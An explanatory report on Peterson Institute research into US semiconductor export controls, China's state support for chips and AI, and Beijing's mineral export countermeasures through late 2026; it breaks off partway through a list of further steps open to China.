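# The Peterson Institute on China's technology policy and its countermeasures to US export controls

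## What is the dispute over chips, and who at the Peterson Institute studies it?

Since 2019 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced semiconductors (chips) and of the machines and software that chipmakers need. US officials cite national security. At first they wanted to keep one Chinese company, Huawei, from supplying the world's 5G phone networks; later they wanted to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence and weapons. China has put state money into building its own chip industry, a goal it had already set in its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, and has retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers need. Both sides mainly use export controls, which are rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so.

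The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) is a Washington think tank founded in 1981 by C. Fred Bergsten, a former Treasury official. It is funded by foundations, companies and individuals, and by income from its publications and endowment. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, named after the institute's founding chairman, made single grants of $5 million or more during the 2010s. In 2014 the journalist David Callahan argued that corporate donors had bought a friendly research agenda. Weisman, the institute's vice president for publications, replied in a letter, *A Response from the Peterson Institute for International Economics*, that donors have no say over conclusions. He listed cases where scholars had gone against donors, including repeated calls for Washington to label China a currency manipulator. The letter is unclear on whether PIIE takes positions as an institution.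 Weisman wrote that "we take stands, issue by issue", but then described several of those stands as the view of a majority of the senior fellows, so it is safest to credit each argument to the person who signed it. By Weisman's account, most of the fellows favour freer trade, which makes doubts about export controls less surprising from them than from defence analysts.

At the Peterson Institute, Chad Bown works on trade policy and has written at length about chips. Martin Chorzempa follows Chinese technology and AI. Cullen Hendrix studies minerals, the focus of much of China's retaliation. Lee Branstetter, a nonresident fellow who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, works on industrial policy, meaning government efforts to build up chosen industries. Adam Posen, a macroeconomist, has been the institute's president since 2013. Some of the relevant work has outside co-authors. For example,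 Bown wrote a survey of chip industrial policy in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* with the China analyst Dan Wang (Bown and Wang 2024).

### Why chips matter to AI, and who makes them

Large AI models learn and answer questions by doing an enormous number of simple multiplications, and specialised chips perform many of them at once. Each new generation of chip packs more transistors into the same area and does more work for the same electricity, so a developer who can buy only older chips needs more of them, pays more for power and waits longer for results. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes chips as "essential building blocks" of AI. While arguing for tighter controls, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner told US lawmakers in 2025 that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had named access to advanced chips as his biggest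 limitation (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*, 2025).

No country makes an advanced chip by itself. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown 2020), a paper in the *East Asian Economic Review*, gives the fullest PIIE description of how the work is divided. In the 1980s most chip companies designed and manufactured their own products, and some, such as Intel and Samsung, still do. But a new factory came to cost more than $10 billion, and many firms stopped building them. These "fabless" firms design and sell chips and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to produce them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The table gives Bown's figures for 2019–20; the exact shares will have changed since.

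| Stage | What it involves | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Working out the chip's circuits | US firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, with 65% of fabless sales |
| Design software | Programs for laying out and checking circuits | Three US-based firms, with about 85% of the market |
| Manufacturing | Printing circuits onto silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US); under 15% of world capacity was on US soil |
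| Equipment | The machines inside the factory | Three California firms, with over 40%; ASML (Netherlands) and Tokyo Electron (Japan), with another third |
| Chemicals and materials | Light-sensitive coatings, etching gases | Japanese firms, with others in the US, China, Taiwan and South Korea |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Cutting up wafers and casing the chips | Mostly firms in Asia, China included; only about 6% of industry revenue |

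Some of these stages are chokepoints, which one country dominates and others cannot soon replace. The usual example is lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern with light. ASML held 75% of that market, with machines priced at more than $120 million each, and it alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. The United States had a modest share of the factories and a very strong position in their inputs. But it did not control all of those inputs, so any attempt to cut China off from equipment also depends on the Dutch and the Japanese.

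By 2012 China was buying more than half of the world's chips, largely to put them into phones, computers and televisions for export. It also sold chips abroad, but Bown notes that these were at least a generation or two behind the most advanced ones, which its device makers imported.

### How a US control reaches a Chinese buyer

Huawei is the best case to follow because Washington had to try three times. In 2019 the company sold about a fifth of the world's smartphones and 27.5% of its 5G base stations. US officials feared that Chinese law could compel Huawei to hand over data crossing its equipment, and that sloppy engineering left the equipment open to hackers. In January 2019 the Justice Department indicted the company for stealing technology and helping Iran evade sanctions, which gave the government legal grounds to act against it.

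The dispute began with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), a final rule from the Commerce office that runs the controls, sets out how organisations are added and removed. To add one, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury must find reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens US security or foreign policy interests. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

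The United States added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the country to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and added 46 more affiliates in August. Anyone who wanted to send them an item under US export jurisdiction then had to apply for a licence, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. A temporary general licence let companies keep running and patching Huawei equipment already in service. This mattered in rural America, where one trade association estimated that as many as a quarter of carriers had some.

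The listing covered a chip shipped from Texas but generally not one that TSMC made in Taiwan, even one designed by Huawei's own chip arm, HiSilicon. Huawei kept buying chips from Taiwan and South Korea.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. If a plant in Taiwan relies on a major piece of equipment that is the product of US technology or software, its chips can fall under US law even if no American handles them. Nearly every advanced factory had such equipment. TSMC and Samsung therefore had to choose between Huawei's orders and American tools, and the US government bet that they would keep the tools.

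The May version covered only chips that Huawei or its affiliates had helped design, so Huawei could still buy a standard chip designed by another firm and made on the same production line. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the design condition. A seller now needed a licence if it knew that the chip would go into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered, or if Huawei was a party to the deal in any role, including as a middleman. The Commerce Department (2020) said this put foreign chips under the same restriction as comparable American ones. It also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, and the temporary licence lapsed except for a narrow allowance for security research.

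In the final rule, officials refused an industry association's request to exempt older kinds of chip that had been on the market since 2011 or before. They did agree to consider applications case by case where the chip could support only 4G or earlier equipment. Suppliers also asked how they could trace their customers' customers. Officials replied that liability depends on knowledge and that the usual guidance on checking buyers applied, so much depends on how thoroughly a seller checks.

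### An industry in someone else's fight

American chip companies opposed most of this. Bown's paper centres on the contrast with the 1980s, when they started a trade dispute with Japan. Their lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association, petitioned the US government in 1985 over Japan's closed market and over dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. Under the Semiconductor Trade Agreement of 1986, Japanese firms limited their sales to the United States, and a secret side letter acknowledged that the Americans expected to win 20% of the Japanese market within five years. When progress was slow, the Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

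The agreement led to a shortage of memory chips and higher prices for American computer makers. Bown writes that this "arguably" sped up the entry of South Korean and then Taiwanese firms, which now make many of the chips over which Washington and Beijing are fighting.

By 2018, when the Trump administration imposed 25% tariffs on Chinese chips, the American chip industry's interests had reversed. It earned more than a third of its revenue from sales to companies in China. Tariffs also gave Washington little leverage by then, since the US share of world chip imports had fallen from 27% in 1995 to 5% in 2019, while China's had risen from 1% to 23%. Washington's leverage came from what American firms sold. Beijing seems to have understood its dependence on those products. It retaliated against nearly $100 billion of US exports but left integrated circuits and chipmaking equipment off the list.

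Bown thought the 2019 controls on Huawei were too broad, because they stopped sales of phone chips when the declared danger was base stations, and also too narrow, because Huawei could buy chips elsewhere. An industry association study found that of more than 50 chip components in a competitive 5G network, only three might run short without American supply. Bown adds that US exports made up just 5% of China's chip imports. That figure, which comes from Chinese customs data, understates American companies' share of the Chinese market because, as the paper explains, many American chips are made in Asia. The companies did not control where those chips shipped from.

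Extending the controls to equipment addressed their narrowness but created a risk that foreign customers would "design out" American tools and buy from someone else. The toolmakers' association reported in 2020 that the May rule had already cost $17 million in sales to firms with no link to Huawei. That is very little for an industry in which one machine can cost $120 million, and the figure came from a lobby with an obvious stake. The longer-term risk is harder to dismiss. In July 2019 Japan announced possible controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers depend on. Within about a year a South Korean firm was reportedly producing an etching gas and preparing to make photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine is far harder to copy than a gas, so the episode shows only that buyers start looking for substitutes as soon as someone threatens their supply.

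In late 2020, Bown could cite one early sign that the controls were working. Huawei had decided that November to sell part of its smartphone business, which he took as an implicit admission that the limits on chips had some effect. But phones were never the stated target, so the sale supports his complaint about the controls' breadth at least as well as it shows that they succeeded.

US policy was also contradictory. Under the Phase One trade agreement of February 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, including chips and chipmaking equipment. Another part of the same administration was blocking sales of both to the most likely customers. Chinese purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment outpaced those of everything else in the deal, which Bown attributed to stockpiling before the next round of controls.

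Bown ended by asking what would have happened if Washington had let American firms sell China all but the most sophisticated chips and had withheld only chipmaking equipment and design software. The firms would have kept the revenue that pays for their research, and Chinese manufacturers would have stayed behind the frontier. He did not say whether such a policy could last politically. The 2022 controls moved some way towards it, since they targeted the most advanced chips and the tools to make them but left most ordinary chips on sale, except to companies on the Entity List.

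Washington was still adding controls in late 2026, when Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, discussed a rule against Chinese use of advanced computing from a distance. The main steps up to the end of 2024 were:

- May 2019: Commerce puts Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, and 46 more in August.
- July 2019: President Trump persuades the Dutch government to block sales of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to Chinese chipmakers, as Ball (2025), in *Testimony by Dean W. Ball*, told Congress.
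- May 2020: Commerce extends the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chips that Huawei designs.
- August 2020: Commerce widens the rule to chips of anyone's design that are bound for Huawei, and lists 38 more affiliates.
- December 2020: Commerce adds SMIC, China's leading foundry, to the Entity List.
- October 2022: Commerce restricts advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making advanced chips, for China as a whole.
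- October 2023: Commerce tightens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under them.
- December 2024: Commerce restricts more chipmaking equipment, including some made outside the United States, along with the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use.

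## Has Chinese state support for chips and AI worked?

State money has helped China build a very large industry in older kinds of chips. China's most advanced chips still trail those from Taiwan and South Korea, and economists have struggled to show that the companies Beijing favoured did better than they would have without help.

The effort began before the US controls. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that set up funding for domestic chip firms, and in May 2015 it announced Made in China 2025. The plan was meant to move Chinese factories from cheap goods to advanced ones and reduce their reliance on foreign technology. It covered ten sectors: information technology (including chips), machine tools and robots, aerospace, ships and offshore equipment, rail, energy-saving and electric vehicles, electrical equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and medicines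 and medical devices. AI was not one of them and got its own national plan in 2017.

*Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, found no explicit self-sufficiency target for chips in the Made in China 2025 plan. Commentators often say the plan required China to make 40% of its own chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, but the 70% figure applied to "core basic components and key basic materials" across manufacturing. A technical roadmap issued alongside the plan projected the chip industry's growth. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treats that projection as a goal for local suppliers to provide half of China's chips by 2020.

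Beijing stopped using the plan's name after the Trump administration cited it to justify tariffs in 2018, but it kept the policies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026), the five-year plan for 2026–2030 deepens the effort in sectors where China still has gaps, including chips, advanced machinery, aerospace, biotechnology and robotics. The list covers work left unfinished under the old plan, so it does not include AI.

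### Where the money comes from

Grants are the most visible form of support but probably not the most important. Boullenois and colleagues found that average grants to listed companies rose by 80% between 2015 and 2023, more slowly than the economy grew, and that firms outside the ten sectors gained at least as much as firms inside them. Tax breaks for innovation grew far faster, by 28.8% a year between 2018 and 2022. Since 2020, the most advanced chip factories have also been eligible for a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax. State banks lent at low rates, public bodies favoured Chinese suppliers, and officials pressed foreign firms that wanted to keep selling in China to move production there.

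The Big Fund, China's state-led investment fund for chips, mostly takes stakes in companies. Blaugher and colleagues put its total since 2014 at more than 683 billion yuan ($94 billion). The third round, which closed in May 2024, raised $47.5 billion, about as much as the first two together. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, cite an OECD finding that government support for two chip companies, the foundry SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup, exceeded 30% of their annual revenue over five years.

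China's state-led chip investment, including provincial money, had passed $150 billion by 2024, roughly three times what the US CHIPS Act set aside. But China buys about a third of the world's chips. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) found that China's subsidies were not exceptional after adjusting for market size. Goldberg is a Yale economist who is also affiliated with PIIE.

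### What company accounts show

Lee Branstetter of PIIE and Guangwei Li of ShanghaiTech University have carried out the most careful test of the plan. Their study matters a lot, partly because there are few others like it. *Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes systematic study of Chinese industrial policy as "still in its infancy".

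Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, had to work out which companies received help under the plan because Beijing never published a list. They searched listed companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2018 for the plan's name and counted a manufacturer as "treated" from the first year its report mentioned the plan. Their main sample covers 1,657 manufacturers listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, with data from 2011 to 2018. Of these, 718 were treated and 939 served as controls.

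They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. Suppose that firms joining a programme go from an average of 10 patents a year to 16, while similar firms that stay out go from 8 to 12. The joiners gained 6 and the others gained 4, so the estimated effect of the programme is 2 patents a year. This estimate is right only if the joiners would also have gained 4 without the programme. If their output was already growing faster than the other firms', some of the 2 comes from that earlier trend.

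The table gives the main estimates. The last column shows 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors. If a range includes zero, the effect could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the plan | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Total subsidies | −10% | −23% to +7% |
| Subsidies for innovation | +20% | +4% to +38% |
| R&D spending as a share of sales | +0.45 percentage points | +0.1 to +0.8 |
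| Chinese invention patents | about +4% | −3% to +12% |
| US patents | about +3% | 0 to +7% |
| Sales per worker | −3% | −6% to +1% |
| Total factor productivity (output from given labour, capital and materials) | +1% | −2% to +5% |
| Profit margin | +3 percentage points | −4 to +11 |

Treated firms received more money for innovation but no more overall, which suggests that officials redirected subsidies instead of adding to them. The firms' research spending also rose as a share of sales, from an average of just under 4%. The working paper's abstract reports little evidence of higher R&D spending, but the authors' later summary reports the increase. Neither patents nor productivity clearly improved, though the estimated range for productivity runs up to 5%, so a modest gain is possible.

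The patent result is the least reliable. Before the treated firms mentioned the plan, their Chinese patenting was already rising faster than the control firms', and officials considered patents when choosing which firms to support. The result also depends on the statistical model. One that leaves out firms with no patents shows a rise of about 26% in Chinese patents, but Branstetter and Li prefer the version in the table because it compares every firm.

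The method of identifying firms that benefited from the plan is also rough. Only 109 of nearly 286,000 subsidy records listed the plan as the reason for the subsidy. The measured effect would be too small if some firms mentioned the plan but received no support from it, while others received support without mentioning it. A check that counted every firm in the targeted industries as a beneficiary gave broadly similar results, except that the increase in innovation subsidies was no longer statistically significant.

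Branstetter and Li still found no significant gain in patents, productivity or profits when they extended their data from 2018 to 2021. The longer period is a better test of a ten-year plan, but they had to assume that no firm had joined or left the programme since 2018. Six years is also short for an industry in which firms take years to build a factory and learn to run it.

For chips in particular, the sample is a bigger problem. Huawei is privately owned and SMIC did not list in Shanghai until 2020, so the main sample includes neither of the two companies at the centre of the dispute. The study also pools all ten sectors, including tractors and trains, so its results could fail to show a breakthrough in chips.

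Whether the policy worked also depends on what Beijing wanted. A factory that replaces a good foreign machine with a worse Chinese one becomes less productive but more self-reliant. Similarly, Boullenois and colleagues report that some Chinese companies meet quotas for local chips by using them in secondary or backup functions, while keeping foreign chips for critical ones. Productivity was an official goal of Made in China 2025, so Branstetter and Li were right to test it. But a government that expects to be cut off from foreign technology may accept lower productivity in exchange for security.

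In *The actual effect of China's "Made in China 2025" initiative*, a 2023 column, Branstetter and Li concluded that the plan's benefits to China, net of the trade conflict it provoked, were "limited at best". They also warned that governments that overrate the plan may copy it and start a subsidy race, and gave the American and European chips acts as examples.

### Sector by sector

The Rhodium and Commission reports instead assess whether China hit its targets. Both come from organizations with reasons to worry about Chinese competition, yet both record many failures.

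| Sector | Boullenois and colleagues (Rhodium) | Blaugher and colleagues (Commission staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Cloud and software targets partly met; limited progress in chips | Chip goals missed |
| Machine tools and robots | Machine tools missed; robots partly met | Machine tools at about 33% of the home market against a target of 80%; robots at 52% against 70% |
| Aerospace | Aircraft missed; aviation parts partly met | Aircraft missed; most space goals met |
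| Ships and offshore equipment | Missed for Chinese-made equipment, though shipbuilders compete globally | Most goals met |
| Rail | Globally competitive | Export goals missed, though China is a world leader |
| Vehicles | Electric fully met; energy-saving missed | Most goals met |
| Electrical equipment | Power generation fully met | Most goals met; behind in high-end transformers |
| Farm machinery | Globally competitive | Mostly missed; foreign brands hold 80% of the high-end market |
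| New materials | Rising share of world patents | Too broad to judge |
| Medicines and medical devices | Target for new drugs met early; still reliant on foreign biological drugs | Drug goals met; most device goals missed |

The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. For ships, Rhodium's target concerns who makes the equipment on board, while the Commission staff gave more weight to who sells the ships. A third tally, by the *South China Morning Post*, found that China had met 86% of more than 260 targets, a much more favorable result than either of the others.

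Neither report can show that the plan caused the successes, because their scorecards lack the control group that Branstetter and Li use. Chinese firms already held over 95% of their home market for wind turbines in 2015, and China was already the largest shipbuilder. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, since a sector can boom while the firms that officials picked do no better than other firms in it. Boullenois and colleagues add that local governments wasted money on duplicate projects and that China's productivity growth stagnated over the decade. This fits Branstetter and Li's result, though many other things also affect national productivity.

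The pattern of successes and failures is probably more informative than the totals. China did well where firms could improve by producing in volume, as with solar panels and batteries, and where foreign companies shared their technology or no company yet led the world. It did badly where a few foreign firms guarded decades of know-how, as with jet engines and advanced chips.

### How far the chip industry has come

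Bown and Wang call China's record in chips "decidedly mixed". When they wrote, Chinese firms led no stage of the supply chain. They were competitive in assembly and packaging, where profits are small, but weak in design software and manufacturing equipment. SMIC was several years behind TSMC. Bown and Wang attribute this to a late start, small scale, a shortage of experienced staff and, more recently, export controls. Buying foreign companies had rarely worked either. Tsinghua Unigroup's 2015 bid for the American memory maker Micron was one of several that the US government discouraged or blocked.

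Progress has been uneven, according to the Commission's figures. Local suppliers met 16.6% of China's demand for chips in 2020, a third of what the roadmap had projected, and Blaugher and colleagues expected the share to reach about 30% by the end of 2025. China's share of world capacity for older chips, those made with processes of 28 nanometres or larger, rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. SMIC became the world's third-largest foundry in early 2024, but had only 6% of global foundry revenue.

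China has lagged in the tools and materials used to make chips. Chinese toolmakers had 16% of their home market in late 2024, although the roadmap had projected 50% by 2020. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, put Chinese firms' share of the domestic market for photoresist coatings at 10% in 2023. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service judged that China also still lagged in advanced logic chips, the kind that run AI models.

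### Did US controls speed up self-reliance?

Bown and Wang thought the US export controls both hurt and helped Chinese chipmakers. The controls made it harder for them to catch up, because they could not buy the best machines. But the controls also gave Chinese companies that used to buy American chips a reason to buy local ones, which brought domestic chipmakers customers they had struggled to win. The US-Japan agreement of 1986 had created a similar opportunity for South Korea and Taiwan.

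A case from farming shows that the second effect can be strong. After Washington restricted dealings with organisations that use forced labour in Xinjiang, China's main cotton region, Chinese-made cotton pickers came to dominate a domestic market that foreign brands had mostly supplied, according to Blaugher and colleagues. But a cotton picker is much easier to copy than a lithography machine.

The share of China's chip demand met locally was on course to nearly double between 2020 and 2025, as US export controls tightened. Beijing was also spending heavily on chips in those years, toward a goal it had set before the US added Huawei to the Entity List, so the controls may not explain the increase. Growth has also been fastest in older chips, where factories could still buy most of the foreign equipment they wanted. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China have risen nearly fourfold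 since 2014, so much of China's self-reliance in chips depends on imported machines.

SMIC surprised many analysts by making an advanced 7-nanometre processor for Huawei with older lithography machines that the controls had not covered. The method is costly and yields too few working chips to meet China's needs. Blaugher and colleagues judge that the controls "likely further delayed" an advanced Chinese industry. The controls probably sped up the switch to local suppliers for ordinary chips and slowed progress on the chips that matter most for AI. The size of either effect is guesswork, since no one can observe how the industry would have developed if China had kept its access to foreign tools.

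### Three races in AI

In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), a podcast interview recorded on 5 October, PIIE's Martin Chorzempa divided the AI contest into three races: frontier capability (who has the strongest models), domestic diffusion (how widely a country's own firms and people use AI) and international diffusion (whose AI the rest of the world adopts). A country can lead in one and trail in another, so anyone who claims that China is "winning" or "losing" needs to specify which race.

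Chorzempa doubted that China's lead in AI adoption is as large as many observers think. He cited an analysis by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who called Chinese adoption of DeepSeek's models "shallow, narrow, and slow". Boullenois and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2025 of China's "leadership in artificial intelligence" and expected it to lift manufacturing. If Chorzempa and Ding are right, that boost will take longer, because a factory gains little from a good model that its engineers seldom use.

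State support for AI also comes with state control. Chorzempa, who wrote a book on Chinese financial technology, argued that Beijing's approach to AI draws on that industry's boom and the crackdown that followed. AI developers face registration and censorship requirements, and officials quietly supervise the labs.

China's chip shortage affects all three races, but it may matter least abroad. Chinese labs tend to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the leading American labs keep theirs proprietary. A company in Brazil or Indonesia can run a Chinese model on its own chips, so a shortage in China won't necessarily hold it back.

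## How do Beijing's countermeasures work, and how much have they hurt?

China has few advanced chips to withhold from the United States, so it retaliates mainly by restricting mineral exports. It refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths (a group of 17 metals, some of them vital to strong magnets). Since 2023 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has required licences to export many of these minerals, banned some sales to American buyers and blacklisted American companies. Prices outside China have risen several-fold, but there is much less evidence that American industry ran short.

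### Licences and lists

Beijing used mineral exports to pressure other countries before it had much of a legal system for doing so. *Beyond Rare Earths*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how China once withheld rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute, and prices rose by more than 80%. China began writing such powers into law in 2020. *China's Recent Trade Measures and Countermeasures* (Sutter, 2021), a report for the US Congress, found that the new laws mirror some American ones in form.

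The Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, lets the government require a licence to export dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. A Chinese exporter applies to MOFCOM and states who the foreign buyer is and how the buyer will use the goods. MOFCOM can approve the sale, refuse it or leave the application undecided, so a licensing rule can work as a ban on one country without naming it.

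Under the same law, MOFCOM keeps an export control list of foreign firms that may not receive Chinese dual-use goods without its permission. Grounds for listing include breaking end-use conditions and endangering China's security, according to *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. A listed firm can still buy ordinary Chinese products. *Dueling lists*, a guide from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, notes that China's rules have no equivalent to the residual category in US rules, which covers nearly all commercial goods.

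Beijing announced the Unreliable Entity List, a separate MOFCOM list, in 2019 and issued rules for it in September 2020. It covers foreign firms that MOFCOM judges to have harmed China's sovereignty or development interests. MOFCOM usually bars them from all trade with China and new investment there, and can also fine them or deny their executives entry. Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with a listed firm, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) explains.

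By WilmerHale's count, China put 2 firms on the Unreliable Entity List in 2023, 3 in 2024 and 76 in 2025, when it also added 82 firms to the export control list. Most of the firms on the Unreliable Entity List are defence companies involved in arms sales to Taiwan. US law already stops them from selling weapons to China, so they had little to lose.

On 22 June 2026, MOFCOM added ten American firms to its export control list, including several drone makers and two rare-earth companies, USA Rare Earth and MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States. MOFCOM said it was responding to the Pentagon, which had named Alibaba, Baidu and dozens of others as Chinese military companies. The same day, China's finance ministry barred government bodies from buying from 46 American firms, most of which were already under some Chinese restriction.

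Squire Patton Boggs thinks the June listing matters because the ten firms depend on Chinese inputs. Chen Bo, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, disagreed, telling Kok (2026) in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* that the firms rely little on China. Neither offered figures for lost output. The listing may matter more for the companies' plans, since both rare-earth firms are building the supply chain that would free American buyers from China.

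### Gallium and germanium

On 3 July 2023, nine months after Washington restricted sales of AI chips to China, MOFCOM announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Gallium goes into radar, LEDs and some chips, and germanium into fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses. Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium of refining zinc, so producers can't simply open a gallium mine when the price rises. Estimates of China's share of raw gallium run from 95% to 99%. For germanium they range from 60% to 92%, a spread that shows how poor the data on these markets are.

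MOFCOM said that the licences were not aimed at any country, but Chinese customs records suggest otherwise. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister 2025), a study for the Swedish National China Centre, found that exports of both metals to the United States and the Netherlands stopped when the rule took effect and had not resumed by October 2025. Buyers in Japan and Germany began to receive licensed shipments after a few months.

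By 3 December 2024, the United States had therefore gone without direct shipments for 16 months. That day, MOFCOM announced a ban on gallium, germanium, antimony (a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition) and superhard materials, one day after Washington restricted more chipmaking equipment. The main new feature was that the ban prohibited anyone, in any country, from passing these goods on to American buyers. Wachtmeister doubts that China can fully enforce this.

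In January 2025 MOFCOM also restricted exports of the technology for extracting gallium. CSIS considers this step important because one Chinese company, Sunresin, produces up to 90% of the resin used in the cheapest method of recovering gallium. Foreign refiners can still use more expensive methods.

### Rare earths, foreign-made goods and AI

In 2025 Beijing began to use minerals in the wider fight over tariffs. In February it required export licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it added seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, are used in magnets for car motors, wind turbines and missiles.

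The package MOFCOM announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. It extended controls to five more rare earths, processing equipment, lithium-ion batteries and graphite for battery anodes. It also required a licence for goods made outside China if they contained even small amounts of the restricted Chinese materials. A Japanese company that built a motor around a Chinese magnet, for example, might have needed Beijing's approval to sell it to a German carmaker. This is close to the American foreign direct product rule, except that it depends on the materials inside the product. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran 2025) called the controls China's strictest on rare earths yet. Beijing suspended them within weeks, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, so there is almost no evidence of how they would work.

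On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 entries, 23 of them concerning AI, to its catalogue of technologies whose export it forbids or restricts. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the draft would forbid the export of core technology from large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would restrict the export of design technology for AI chips built in stacked layers.

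The draft covers restricted models that a company deploys overseas but not access through an application programming interface, which lets customers query a model running elsewhere, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so foreign companies could keep using the open-weight models that Chinese labs have already released. MOFCOM called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country. The revision looks more like an attempt to keep valuable know-how at home than a direct reply to any US rule.

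### What is still in force

The suspensions that Beijing agreed to in late 2025 were due to expire in November 2026, and China renewed them for only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that MOFCOM gave no details beyond the new expiry date for the rare earth suspension, 10 January 2027. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reported that China also extended its pause on some tariffs and port fees, and that Washington extended several of its own suspensions.

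Two weeks later MOFCOM also suspended the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that a separate clause of the 2024 order, which forbids dual-use exports to American military users, has stayed in force. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that the suspension never covered the April 2025 rare-earth licences.

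| Measure | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony | 2023–24 | Not suspended |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum | February 2025 | Not among the suspended measures |
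| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Unreliable Entity List: 11 US firms | April 2025 | Suspended until January 2027 |
| Export control list: 16 US firms | April 2025 | Suspended until January 2027 |
| Five more rare earths, batteries, and goods made abroad | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Export control list: 10 US firms | June 2026 | In force |
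| 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI | October 2026 | Draft, published for comment |

### Hendrix on the early damage

The Peterson Institute's main account of these measures is Hendrix's short 2025 memo, *China, Mineral Coercion, and US National Security Risks*. Hendrix counted 17 minerals under Chinese export controls, seven of them rare earths. (Wachtmeister's timeline lists 16 because it omits titanium.) Hendrix wrote that such controls were not "a nuclear option" and that past ones had little effect on US imports of graphite or of products made with gallium and germanium.

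Antimony oxide was the exception. China's share of US imports fell from an average of 63% between January and November 2024 to an average of 6% from the December ban through March 2025. Chinese customs recorded no shipments to the United States after the ban, so the remaining 6% may have already been in transit or have come through other countries. The dollar value of US imports still roughly doubled, and Hendrix attributed much of the increase to higher prices.

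The value of imports can rise while their volume falls. Suppose American firms spend $10 million on 1,000 tonnes of a metal, at $10,000 a tonne, and 630 tonnes come from China. China then cuts its shipments to 30 tonnes, and other countries raise theirs from 370 tonnes to 470, so the total falls to 500 tonnes. If competition for supplies pushes the price up to $40,000 a tonne, the firms spend $20 million, twice as much as before, for half as much metal. China's share has dropped from 63% to 6%. Hendrix did not give tonnages, so it is unclear from his figures whether American buyers of antimony got less of it or simply paid more.

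He also listed seven further steps open to China, in rough order of how exposed they would leave the United States:

1. Press mineral exporters in Africa and Southeast Asia to sell less to American buyers, which could affect widely used metals such as nickel and cobalt.
2. Sabotage American mineral start-ups or steal their designs, since small firms tend to have weak cybersecurity.
3. Offer European countries cheap minerals and refining technology so that they do not join American supply projects.
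4. Turn controls on and off to frighten investors away from rival mines, or to lure them into projects that will soon fail.
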